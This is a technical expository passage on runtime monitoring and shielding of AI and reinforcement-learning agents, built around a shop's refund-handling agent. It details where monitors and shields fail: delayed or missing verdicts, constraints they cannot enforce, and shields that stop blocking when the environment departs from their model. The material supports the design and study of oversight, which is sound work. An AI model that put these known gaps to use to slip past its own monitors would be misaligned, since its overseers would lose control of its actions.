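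Simplifying a formula by progression does not always reveal that it has become impossible to satisfy. Take the earlier conflict between C and the rule that the agent sends at most one confirmation, G(confirm → XG ¬confirm). After "authenticate, approve, refund, confirm, refund", the remaining formula contains both F confirm and G ¬confirm. A compiled monitor for the combined rules reports "false" at the second refund. A rewriting monitor does not, because neither conjunct is false by itself. It reports the violation only if the agent sends another confirmation, and otherwise stays inconclusive forever.

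The monitor could test after each step whether any trace satisfies the remaining formula, but this test is PSPACE-complete, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

Bauer and colleagues describe the same kind of delay in monitors that use tableaux, which also break a formula into parts step by step. The delay can depend solely on how the formula is written. The formula G((refund → small) ∨ F false) means the same as B because F false can never hold, but after a 50-dollar refund, rewriting leaves F false as an open obligation. The monitor then keeps waiting unless its programmer has added a rule for this case. Bauer and colleagues concede that an early verdict can be harder to understand. In the example with two refunds, the compiled monitor reports a violation when the agent has broken neither rule.

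### Four verdicts for traces that end

"Inconclusive" covers two situations that a shop would want to tell apart. After "authenticate", the agent owes the customer nothing, but after an unconfirmed refund it does. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, separate the two by also asking what the result would be if the trace ended now. For an LTLf formula φ and the trace so far, u, the verdict is

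- permanently satisfied, if u satisfies φ and so does every finite continuation of u
- currently satisfied, if u satisfies φ but some continuation violates it
- currently violated, if u violates φ but some continuation satisfies it
- permanently violated, if u violates φ and so does every continuation

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that one automaton is enough for all four verdicts. The monitor's builder makes the automaton for φ deterministic and labels each state in advance. An accepting state gets the label "permanently satisfied" if it leads only to accepting states, and "currently satisfied" otherwise. A non-accepting state gets "permanently violated" if it leads only to non-accepting states, and "currently violated" otherwise. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) uses the term "currently", where De Giacomo and colleagues write "temporarily".

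In the session below, the agent pays a refund and then answers three questions from the customer before it sends the confirmation.

| Step | Action | A: no refund until approval | C: every refund eventually confirmed | D: every refund confirmed within three actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | authenticate | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| 2 | approve | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
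| 3 | refund of 30 dollars | permanently satisfied | currently violated | currently violated |
| 4 | answer | permanently satisfied | currently violated | currently violated |
| 5 | answer | permanently satisfied | currently violated | currently violated |
| 6 | answer | permanently satisfied | currently violated | permanently violated |
| 7 | confirm | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | permanently violated |

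The approval at step 2 permanently satisfies A. C is satisfied again at step 7, but D cannot be, because its deadline passed at step 6. C and D can never be permanently satisfied, since the agent might always pay another refund.

When the session ends, the current verdict becomes final. If the customer leaves after step 5, the session violates both C and D, although neither was permanently violated while it ran. Xiao and colleagues give the condition that prevents this. If every trace that violates a requirement has a permanently violated prefix, checking during the session and checking the finished trace find the same violations, provided the environment met the shop's assumptions about it. On finite traces, A and B meet the condition. C and D don't, because a session can end too soon after a refund.

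Separate monitors for each requirement can also fail to detect a conflict between requirements. De Giacomo and colleagues use a ticket-booking process in which a customer who has paid must eventually get a ticket, and no customer can both get a ticket and cancel. Suppose a customer pays, accepts the terms and then cancels. None of the separate monitors changes its verdict at the cancellation, but a joint monitor for all the rules moves to "permanently violated", because the customer now needs a ticket that the rules forbid. Before the cancellation, the joint monitor can also list the actions that would cause a permanent violation if taken next. The number of states in the joint monitor can be as large as the product of the individual monitors' state counts, which for the shop's A, B, C and D means at most 3 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 60 states.

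### Requirements that never get a final verdict

On an unending trace, C is inconclusive after every step, since no prefix proves or refutes it. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix ugly if no finite continuation of it leads to "true" or "false". After an ugly prefix, the shop gains nothing by keeping the monitor on. Following a 2006 definition by Pnueli and Zaks, Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. For C, every prefix is ugly, including the empty one, so C is not monitorable. The 43 formulas whose monitors had a single state are not monitorable for the same reason.

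Every safety property is monitorable. After any prefix, either some finite continuation permanently violates the property, or none does and the property is guaranteed to hold whatever happens next. The same argument works for co-safety properties, where every satisfying trace has a finite prefix that guarantees satisfaction. E is a co-safety property because an approval before any refund guarantees that it holds.

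Some monitorable properties are neither safety nor co-safety properties. Bauer and colleagues give the example ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p. It is monitorable because, while the verdict is open, a step with r makes the formula true and a step with none of the three propositions makes it false. It is not a safety property, since a trace in which only q holds forever violates it, but no finite prefix proves the violation. It is not a co-safety property either, since a trace in which only p holds forever satisfies it, but no finite prefix proves that it does.

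A monitor may never reach a verdict even when a property is monitorable, as E shows. An approval or a refund would settle E at any time, but an agent that idles forever produces neither, so it violates E while the monitor stays inconclusive. For C, the shop can get a final verdict by ending its sessions or by setting a deadline as in D. Otherwise, it can still use "currently violated" as a list of outstanding work, though not as a verdict on the agent.

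### What a monitor can enforce by halting the run

A monitor that sees each action before it takes effect can also prevent violations. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it observes only the steps so far and must either let the next step through or halt the run.

Suppose a monitor lets every trace in a property P run undisturbed and halts every trace outside P. If a trace σ is outside P, the monitor halts it after some finite prefix. That decision depends only on the prefix, so the monitor also halts every other trace that begins with it, and none of those traces can be in P. Every trace outside P therefore has a prefix with no continuation in P, which makes P a safety property by definition. Schneider's result also rules out enforcing requirements such as non-interference, because a monitor that observes only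 one trace cannot compare it with others.

A and B fit this scheme well because the monitor halts the session just before an unapproved or oversized refund, and the shortened session satisfies both requirements. However, the monitor must detect the violation before the call runs. Xiao and colleagues' monitor can check a call's arguments in advance, but it can check the result only once the call has returned it. So it could block a 50-dollar refund, but not a database query whose answer turns out to contain confidential data.

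Halting the agent does not enforce every safety property. It works only for requirements that a session still satisfies when cut short. Suppose the agent has paid a refund and taken two more actions without confirming, and now proposes a third that is not a confirmation. Halting prevents the third action, but the customer still has no confirmation, so the session violates D. The monitor would have had to intervene before the refund, when the agent might still have met the deadline.

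### Monitors that edit the agent's actions

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker replied to Schneider that real monitors can do more than halt. *Edit Automata* (2005) describes monitors that transform a program's sequence of actions before it reaches the outside world. An edit automaton can suppress an action, insert one of its own, or hold actions back and release them later. To enforce a property, the monitor must always produce output that satisfies it, and must leave the program's own sequence essentially unchanged if that sequence already satisfies it. Without the second requirement, a monitor that suppressed everything would enforce C.

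An edit automaton can enforce C by holding back each refund, along with every action after it, until the agent issues a confirmation. It then releases the whole batch in the original order. If the agent never issues the confirmation, the refund never takes effect. At every moment, the actions that have taken effect satisfy C.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended this idea to infinite traces in *Run-Time Enforcement of Nonsafety Policies* (2009). They showed that edit automata can enforce every renewal property that is decidable on finite traces and true of the empty trace. A renewal property is one that an infinite trace satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. C is a renewal property because a trace satisfies it exactly when the agent is out of debt infinitely often. FG confirm is not a renewal property, because if the agent alternates forever between confirming and idling,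 infinitely many prefixes end in a confirmation and so satisfy the formula, but the full trace violates it.

The proof treats actions as symbols that a monitor can store and release later. But the shop's refund is a tool call, and the agent needs its result to decide what to do next. The monitor has no result to return while it holds the refund. If the agent waits for one, it never writes the confirmation that would release the refund. The agent could instead write the confirmation without knowing whether the refund will go through, but the confirmation would be false if the payment system then rejected the refund. Any order lookup after the refund also has to wait in the queue, so the agent can't get the information it asked for.

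Ligatti, Bauer and Walker also studied a stricter standard, precise enforcement, which rules out such delays by requiring the monitor to pass on each action of an acceptable sequence before the next one arrives. They found that if the program can produce any sequence of actions, edit automata then enforce no more than halting monitors do. Under C, for example, the monitor has to let an approved refund through at once because a confirmation may follow, but the agent may then stop without sending one.

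Insertion can still help if the monitor also reacts to the end of a session, which the formal model does not provide for. The shop's monitor could send a standard confirmation whenever a customer leaves with a refund unconfirmed. It could also enforce D by sending the confirmation when the deadline is one action away. Both depend on the message going through, and a single attempt at the last moment is a weak guarantee when each attempt has a failure rate of 0.05. The monitor cannot enforce E, because someone else must grant the approval and the monitor can only insert a request for it.

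A monitor can require compensation for an action that has already happened. De Giacomo and colleagues show how to write a requirement that takes effect only once another is permanently violated. In their booking process, a customer who has both cancelled and collected a ticket must return it. The shop could similarly require the agent to ask the customer to return an unapproved refund. The trace would still violate A, and getting the money back would depend on the customer.

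When nobody can delay or undo an action, the monitor's last chance to intervene is just before the call. Whether to allow a refund under C or D then depends on whether a confirmation can still follow in time. The trace so far doesn't show this, so a component that decides in advance needs an environment model, as a shield does.

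## Shields that keep a reinforcement-learning agent safe

Suppose the shop's agent sends its confirmations through a mail service that sometimes shuts down for maintenance. The service gives notice one action in advance, then stays down for an unknown number of actions. Under requirement D, a confirmation must follow every refund within three actions. If the agent pays a refund just after the notice, a monitor that checks only the next step allows it, because the refund itself breaks no rule. But if the service then stays down for three actions, the agent will miss the deadline whatever it does. A compiled monitor, which checks every continuation of the trace, also wrongly allows the refund. It has no information about the mail service, so it includes continuations in which a confirmation goes out while the service is down.

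A shield is a component that restricts or replaces an agent's actions so that a specification holds. Shields for other kinds of reactive system date from 2015. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and can therefore do damage during training as well as afterwards. Preventing a violation may require acting well in advance, which the paper compares to a car heading for a cliff that has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

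### Solving the safety game

A shield's designer needs two automata. One represents the safety specification, and the other models the environment by listing the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities. Running the two side by side produces a game in which the agent picks an action and the environment picks any outcome the model allows. The agent wins if the specification is never violated. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can always satisfy the specification, whatever the environment does. Treating the mail service as an opponent, although it isn't really one, covers every outcome in the model, however unlikely.

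The winning region comes from repeated deletion. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, write each pass with an operator called CPre. Let f(x, u) be the set of states that can follow state x after action u. Then

CPre(S) = {x : f(x, u) ⊆ S for at least one action u}.

The computation starts with the states that do not already violate the specification. Each pass deletes from the current set S any state outside CPre(S), because the environment can force the game out of S from those states. When a pass deletes nothing, the remaining set is the winning region.

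In the shop, the automaton for D has five states. They are clear, with no refund awaiting confirmation; three, two and one, for the number of actions left in which to confirm; and broken. The mail service has three states, and the agent knows the current one before it acts:

- Up: the next state is up or closing.
- Closing: the next state is down.
- Down: the next state is down or up.

A confirmation goes out if the service is up or closing, and fails if it is down. A failed attempt still uses up an action. The product has 5 × 3 = 15 states.

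| Pass | Deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | broken, with the service up, closing or down | D is already violated |
| 1 | one left, service down | No confirmation can go out, so every action leads to broken |
| 2 | two left, service down | Every action uses up one of the two, and the service may stay down, which leads to the state deleted in pass 1 |
| 3 | three left, service down | In the same way, every action may lead to the state deleted in pass 2 |
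| 4 | nothing | Every remaining state has an action that cannot lead to a deleted state |

Nine states remain. In each, the shield allows the actions whose every possible outcome is in the winning region:

| | Service up | Service closing | Service down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | any action | anything except a refund | anything except a refund |
| Three left | any action | confirm only | deleted |
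| Two left | any action | confirm only | deleted |
| One left | confirm only | confirm only | deleted |

The shield blocks the refund that the monitor let through. It also blocks refunds while the service is down, because the model does not guarantee that the service will come back at the next step.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the water runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since closing it earlier could drain the tank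 before the valve may reopen.

### What the shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield of this kind is correct under two conditions. The game must start in the winning region, and the environment model must include everything the real environment can do. Every trace the agent produces under the shield then satisfies the specification, and the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. The proof does not depend on how well or how quickly the agent learns, so the guarantee also holds during training.

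The shield also provably interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only when, in some environment consistent with the model and the history so far, taking that action would leave a positive probability of violating the specification, whatever the agent did next. A more detailed model could rule out that environment and let the shield allow the action. A coarse model is still safe if its only errors are extra outcomes that can't actually occur, and it can omit anything irrelevant to the specification.

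If the model leaves out possible outcomes, the shield can allow actions that lead to a violation. Suppose the mail service crashes without notice, which the model excludes. With two actions left and the service up, the shield allows the agent to answer a customer's question. If the service then crashes, the agent has one action left and no way to send the confirmation. The formal guarantee still holds in a technical sense, because the specification can fail only after the environment does something the model excludes. Alshiekh and colleagues count every state that contradicts the model as a win for the agent. Their shield therefore stops blocking actions once the environment departs from the model, which is when a shop would most want protection.

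The shield also depends on grounding. If it classifies a closing service as up, it applies the permissions for the wrong state, even if its model is correct.

Some researchers have tried to build shields without a model of the environment. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, build one from a user-written list of unsafe actions and limit their analysis to deterministic MDPs. The user still has to know which actions are unsafe in which states. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that some such knowledge is unavoidable whenever an action's safety depends on the state of the environment, which is a serious obstacle for agents whose environment nobody can model.

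### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, so the agent in effect learns in a smaller MDP without the unsafe actions. A post-posed shield checks the action after the agent has chosen it, passing on a safe action unchanged and replacing an unsafe one. This version also works for an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. Later papers use the terms "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" inconsistently. Corsi and colleagues use "pre-shielding" for shielding during training and "post-shielding" for shielding during deployment.

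When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn about the action it proposed. The designer can assign that action either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent has no reason to stop proposing the action. Neither option guarantees that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe one, and the agent can learn about several actions in a single step.

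A learning algorithm can still converge when a shield is in place. The environment and the shield together form an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), so an algorithm that converges on MDPs also converges with the shield. This argument requires that the agent can observe both the environment's state and the shield's, and that the shield's rule for choosing replacement actions doesn't change over time.

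Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded agents with unshielded ones on five tasks. Most of the agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state, or a deep Q-network, which makes the same estimates with a neural network.

| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot visits regions of a 9×9 grid in a set order | No crashes, and no more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 seconds | The shielded agent incurred no penalties for violations. An unshielded agent with large penalties never reached the maximum reward |
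| Robot shares a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 seconds | Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrected ones found the best path |
| Car drives clockwise around a block | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds | The shielded car never crashed and learned faster. The unshielded one was still crashing at the end |
| Atari submarine game *Seaquest* | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not without divers while there is enough oxygen | not given | The shielded agent broke neither rule and performed about as well as the unshielded one |
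| Water tank | As above | under 1 second | All agents found an optimal policy, the shielded ones much sooner |

The lack of violations is expected from the proof if the model is correct, and a correct model was easy to build for these tasks. The models of the two grids were exact. In *Seaquest*, the agent learned from screen images, while the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator. The experiments are more informative about learning, and they suggest that a shield reduces reward only slightly and often speeds up training.

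An agent that trains under a shield may depend on it afterwards. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. In one setting, the rewards encouraged an agent to win by cutting off the other snake, a risky tactic. After training, each version of this agent played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

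| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with a penalty for every blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, with a penalty for every blocked action | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well. With it off, the agent trained without a shield won most often, probably because it had experienced collisions and learned what causes them. A shield's guarantee therefore applies to the agent and shield together, not to the agent alone.

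### Shields that accept some risk

The shields so far block any action that could lead to a violation. In the earlier example of unreliable confirmations, the agent misses the deadline in D for only one refund in 8,000, but a shield for D would block every refund. A shop would probably prefer to limit the probability of a violation instead.

Jansen and colleagues' probabilistic shield, which Könighofer and colleagues build on, compares the risk of each action with the lowest risk available in the same state. An action's risk is the probability of a violation within the next k steps if the agent makes the safest choices afterward. The shield allows an action if δ times its risk is at most the lowest risk, where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes this test.

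*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that such δ-shields do not guarantee that the total risk stays below a chosen limit. In one example, an agent passes through three stages. The last stage always carries a 10% risk of disaster, and each of the others carries a 10% risk only if the agent takes a risky action there. The lowest possible total risk is 10%. A risky action at the first stage raises that minimum to 19%, which is less than double, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it. At the second stage, the same comparison allows another risky action. An agent that takes both has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, which exceeds a limit of 20%. A δ-shield can also be too strict, because it blocks every action that carries any risk if the safest action carries none.

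Ideally, a probabilistic shield would be both safe and permissive. It is safe if every agent using it stays within the risk limit, and permissive if it never changes the actions of an agent that would stay within the limit without it. The ordinary shield is both when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP for which no shield is both.

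The shop example can illustrate their proof. Suppose 1% of customers come from region X, 1% come from region Y, and skipping an extra check for any of them always violates a rule. The shop accepts violations in at most 1% of sessions. An agent that skips the check in both regions has a violation rate of 2%, so a safe shield must intervene in at least one region, say X. A second agent skips the check in X but always performs it in Y, so its violation rate is 1%, which is acceptable. But when a customer from X arrives, the history and the proposed action are the same as for the first agent, so the shield intervenes again and is therefore not permissive. If the shield intervenes in Y, the same argument applies with the regions swapped. Whether an agent stays within the limit depends on what it would do in sessions the shield is not observing.

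Heck and colleagues then describe several shields that give up part of the ideal:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the agent makes the safest choices in all other sessions. It adds up the extra risk taken in the current one and intervenes when the total exceeds the limit. In the shop, it allows skipping in both regions, so it is permissive but not safe.
- A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous choices in all other sessions. It forbids skipping in either region, so it is safe but stricter than necessary.
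- A saturated shield divides up the permitted risk in advance. It might allow skipping in X and forbid it in Y. It is safe, and it could not allow any further policy without becoming unsafe.

Saturated shields exist for every MDP, but Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that produces one directly. They instead work towards one gradually, starting from a shield that allows only the safest actions. They take a log of an agent's choices, each with the history that led to it, and add the choices to the shield one at a time. After each addition, they compute the highest risk that any agent could now reach under the shield, and undo the addition if this risk exceeds the limit. The order matters because an early addition can raise the risk enough that adding a more useful choice later would exceed the limit.

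The log can also grow while the agent works, as long as the shield changes only between sessions. If the shop updated its shield during a session, it could allow skipping when a customer from X arrived, because it had not yet allowed anything for Y. Starting from the same shield, it could also allow skipping when a customer from Y arrived. Each update looks safe alone, but the resulting violation rate is 2%.

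In one of Heck and colleagues' tests, a simulated delivery drone crashed with probability 0.24 when it pursued its reward without a shield. With the limit set at 0.2, the shields performed as follows:

| Shield | Crash probability | Share of the drone's actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Safest actions only | 0 | 21% |
| δ-shield, in a version that adds a fixed allowance of risk | 0.24 | 100% |
| Built between runs | 0.16 | 54% |
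| Built from a log in advance | 0.20 | 66% |

The advantage did not hold when the drone picked its actions at random. In that case, the shields built from data allowed 72% of actions, no more than the shield that allowed only the safest ones. The δ-shield allowed 84%, with a crash probability of 0.05, well within the limit. A δ-shield can thus be both safe and permissive, but it guarantees neither.

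The new shields are fast enough for many uses. In simulation, the version that updates between runs handled 700 to 1,800 queries per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the simplest shield, and the shields built from data added less than 500 MB of memory. However, Heck and colleagues assume full knowledge of the MDP, including its probabilities, whereas an ordinary shield needs only a list of possible outcomes. A shop that estimated its mail service's failure rate at 0.05 when the true rate was 0.2 would lose the guarantee.

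### Computing a shield while the agent runs

The shields above need a safety analysis of the whole model before the agent starts, and the number of state-action pairs grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) proposed analysing only the states that the agent could reach soon. For example, while a robot travels down a corridor, an online shield can work out which turns at the end will be safe.

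In their 2022 paper, Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 of these computations for each setting in Snake, where a player makes decisions only at crossings. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average and about 3 seconds at worst, and looking almost 30 steps ahead took more than 10 seconds on average. For comparison, Jansen and colleagues had needed about 6 hours to compute a shield in advance for a similar game, looking only 10 steps ahead.

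A shield with a limited horizon has a milder form of the monitor's problem. In the shop, paying a refund while the mail service is closing leads to a violation at the fourth action, counting the refund, so a shield that checks only the first three would allow it. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points, though this doesn't rule out traps further ahead. They give no upper bound on computation time, so the agent must be able to wait safely if the shield isn't ready.

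Sometimes the specification changes while the agent runs. Corsi and colleagues study a robot that discovers obstacles only as it approaches them. They divide the area around the robot into cells, any of which may contain an obstacle. They solve one game per cell in advance to produce a shield for that cell, because even their coarsest grid has 400 cells, and preparing a shield for every combination of obstacles would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games. When the robot discovers obstacles, their method combines the shields for those cells by keeping only the actions that all of them allow.

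Keeping only the actions that both shields allow can leave some states with no allowed action. This happens in the shop if it adds the earlier rule that the agent sends at most one confirmation per session. Suppose the agent has already sent one and then pays a second refund. When one action remains before the deadline, the shield for D allows only a confirmation, and the shield for the new rule allows anything except a confirmation. Corsi and colleagues therefore run the deletion procedure again on the combined shield. In the shop, the procedure deletes the state with one action left, then those with two and three left, and so blocks the second refund. Running it on the combined shield is faster than starting over because the separate shields have already removed many of the transitions.

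Preparation took 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Updating the shield took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than recomputing it from scratch. But the simulated robot moves in steps of 0.1 seconds, so an update that takes seconds would be too slow for a real robot at that rate.

When a new shield takes over, the robot might also already be in a state from which it cannot be kept safe. To prevent this, Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the robot's field of view as an obstacle, and keep using the old shield until the new one covers the robot's current state. They prove that this keeps the robot safe as long as the obstacles do not move. Their method changes the specification but not the model of the robot's motion. For cases where the model is wrong, Könighofer and colleagues describe earlier work by Pranger and colleagues,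 who re-estimate the model's probabilities during the run and periodically compute a new shield from them, although the agent relies on the faulty model until it is corrected.

In some of Corsi and colleagues' simulations, the robot got stuck and made no further progress, which a rule against collisions allows.

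## Shields that also enforce liveness

A safety shield cannot make an idle agent do useful work, because idling never violates A, B or D. The same problem can arise in the middle of a session. Suppose the agent has paid a refund, so C now requires a confirmation but sets no deadline. The agent earns a reward for each question it answers and none for a confirmation, so it keeps answering questions. If it does this forever, it violates C, even though each answer is harmless.

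### Why blocking bad actions is not enough

A safety shield can wait to intervene until the agent's next action might leave the winning region. Under C, this never happens while the mail service stays up, because the agent can always give one more answer and still confirm afterwards. No finite prefix violates C, so a shield that intervenes only when necessary would never intervene.

The designer also has to decide how much delay to allow, because C has no most permissive shield. For safety this is easy, since the ordinary shield never blocks an agent that already satisfies the specification. For C, one shield might allow at most 10 answers before the confirmation, another 11, and so on. Each enforces C and permits more than the one before. But a shield that permitted everything any of them permits would always allow another answer, so it would allow endless delay and fail to enforce C.

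*Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) showed that this can happen in games for omega-regular properties. It also proved that there is always a winning strategy that allows everything the memoryless winning strategies do. A memoryless strategy chooses its action from the current state alone. In the shop, this result guarantees very little freedom. If a memoryless agent answers a question while a refund is unconfirmed and the service is up, it will do the same whenever it returns to that state. A memoryless agent can therefore be sure of satisfying C only by confirming at once.

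*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) instead assigns a penalty to each blocked action and scores a strategy by its long-run average penalty per step. A best strategy always exists under this measure, but which one is best depends on the penalties the designer sets.

### Strategy templates

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, describe a family of winning strategies by a few local conditions on moves, where a move is the choice of one action in one state. They call this description a strategy template. The shop example uses requirement C and the earlier mail service, which may go down indefinitely after one action's notice.

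| Part of the template | Condition | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe moves | The agent never takes them | Paying a refund while the service is closing or down; doing anything except confirming while a refund is unconfirmed and the service is closing |
| Co-live moves | The agent takes them only finitely often | None |
| Live groups | If the agent is infinitely often in a state that offers a move from the group, it takes moves from the group infinitely often | Confirming while a refund is unconfirmed and the service is up |

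A liveness requirement can also be a reason to block actions. For example, paying a refund just before the service goes down for good is an unsafe move, because no later choice can satisfy C. Co-live moves matter for requirements such as FG ¬refund, under which the agent must eventually stop paying refunds permanently.

Forbidding the unsafe moves rules out no winning strategy, but requiring the live groups can. Suppose the agent can also pass a confirmation to a colleague, who either sends it or hands it back. An agent that always asks the colleague first, and sends the confirmation itself only when the colleague hands it back, satisfies C. But if the colleague never hands one back, the agent never takes the move in the live group, so its strategy violates the template.

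Computing a template has the same worst-case running time as the standard algorithm for solving the game. Templates for several requirements can be combined unless they conflict. C conflicts with the earlier rule of at most one confirmation per session, because after a second refund the only move in the live group is unsafe. Anand and colleagues resolve such conflicts by requiring the agent to visit the states where they occur only finitely often, and then recomputing the templates. The agent cannot leave the states that follow a second refund, so that refund becomes unsafe. This procedure can miss some states from which the agent could win, but it found all of them in each of 1,400 benchmark games.

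In these games, the players take turns. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) extends the method to players who move simultaneously. There, a template for an FG requirement also needs live groups, because co-live moves alone no longer ensure progress.

### Shifting the agent's choices

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, turn templates into shields for agents that have finished training. STAR stands for "Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shield". The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action, and the shield adjusts these probabilities before the agent draws one:

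1. It sets the probability of every unsafe move to zero.
2. For each co-live move, it counts how often the agent has taken the move so far, and subtracts γ times this count from the probability.
3. For each live group, it counts how many chances the agent has passed up since it last took a move from the group. It adds γ times this count to the probability of the group's moves.
4. It replaces negative values with zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at most a small threshold θ, and rescales again.

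The parameter γ controls how hard the shield pushes. Suppose that while a refund is unconfirmed and the service is up, the shop's agent answers a question with probability 0.9 and confirms with probability 0.1. With θ = 0.05, the shield changes the probability of a confirmation as follows:

| Chances passed up so far | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
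| 20 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 34 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 170 | 1 | 1 |

The probability reaches 1 because the threshold eventually removes the option of answering. In general, the count for a live group cannot exceed (1/θ − 1)/γ, or 1 if that is larger. A STAR thus enforces C by limiting how many chances to confirm the agent may pass up, which is a stricter requirement than C. This limit is a safety property, so the shield can detect from a finite prefix when it must act. The limit applies to chances rather than time, so periods when the mail service is unavailable do not count toward it.

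### Guarantees and their price in reward

Anand and colleagues prove that for any γ above zero, an agent that starts in the winning region satisfies the specification. The shield's designer must know which outcomes each action can have, but doesn't need to know their probabilities. The agent's own policy must give every action a positive probability, which a slight adjustment can ensure.

The designer can treat random events as an opponent's moves and guarantee the specification on every trace, or treat them as random and guarantee it with probability 1. Under the second option, if a service in the shop is down but has some chance of coming back at every step, it eventually comes back with probability 1, and the template for C no longer needs any unsafe moves.

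Operators can change γ during a run. A robot's operator might raise γ when the battery is low so that the robot goes to its charging station sooner. But the limit on passed-up chances is guaranteed only if the parameters stay fixed. An operator who kept lowering γ as the number of passed-up chances rose could remove the limit.

A small γ also keeps the loss of reward small. For every ε > 0, some choice of γ and θ keeps the shielded agent's reward within ε of the unshielded agent's, under conditions that depend on how the designer measures reward:

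- For discounted reward, which gives later rewards less weight, every state must be in the winning region.
- For average reward over an infinite run, the agent must also be able to get from every state to every other. The basic result covers requirements of the form GF, and a further condition extends it to other omega-regular specifications.

Without the extra condition, enforcing a liveness requirement could permanently prevent the agent from earning reward. For example, if a confirmation closed the session permanently, an agent that earned its reward by answering questions would lose all later reward, however small γ was.

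Even under these conditions, the shielded agent may come close to the best average without reaching it. Bouyer and colleagues describe a game in which a player must keep returning to a state where it loses some reward. The player achieves the best average only by returning at longer and longer intervals, which requires unlimited memory. A STAR with fixed parameters has bounded counters, so its intervals cannot grow forever.

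The result for average reward is also less impressive than it sounds. Anand and colleagues point out that if the agent can get from every state to every other and gives every action a positive probability, it visits every state infinitely often with probability 1 even without a shield. Those visits may be extremely rare, though, and in practice the shield helps by making them more frequent.

In their main experiment, Anand and colleagues measured this effect in *FactoryBot*, where a simulated robot moves through a grid of 5×5 to 13×13 cells with random walls. The robot learned to maximise its average reward, and the shield then required it to visit a target region infinitely often. The researchers ran 383 grids for 100,000 steps each and compared the shield with a naive method that just made the robot's choices more random.

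The shielded robot visited the target far more often than the robot using the naive method did at a similar loss of reward. Under the naive method, visits remained very infrequent because the robot wandered all over the grid and reached the target by accident. Raising γ increased visits but lowered the reward, which fell more steeply in the 189 grids where the target was far from the reward than in the 194 where it was close. Anand and colleagues did not compare STARs with the most similar earlier shields, whose software they could not obtain. They also used a STAR in the simulator *LunarLander* to guide a craft onto a landing pad after it had learned to land safely anywhere, but they published only recordings of this test.

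### Assumptions about the environment

A designer who treats the mail service as an opponent has to forbid some refunds merely because the service might never return. Another option is to write down the assumption that it always does. Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is a fragment of LTL for specifications of this kind:

(initₑ ∧ G stepₑ ∧ GF goalₑ) → (initₛ ∧ G stepₛ ∧ GF goalₛ)

The left side lists assumptions about the environment, and the right side lists guarantees the system must keep if those assumptions hold. Each side has an initial condition, a rule for every step and one or more goals that must recur forever. For C, the shop could assume GF ¬down and guarantee GF ¬owing, where owing is true while a refund is unconfirmed.

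Software can solve a GR(1) game in time polynomial in the number of game states, although this number can double with each new proposition. Constructing a controller from a general LTL formula can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length.

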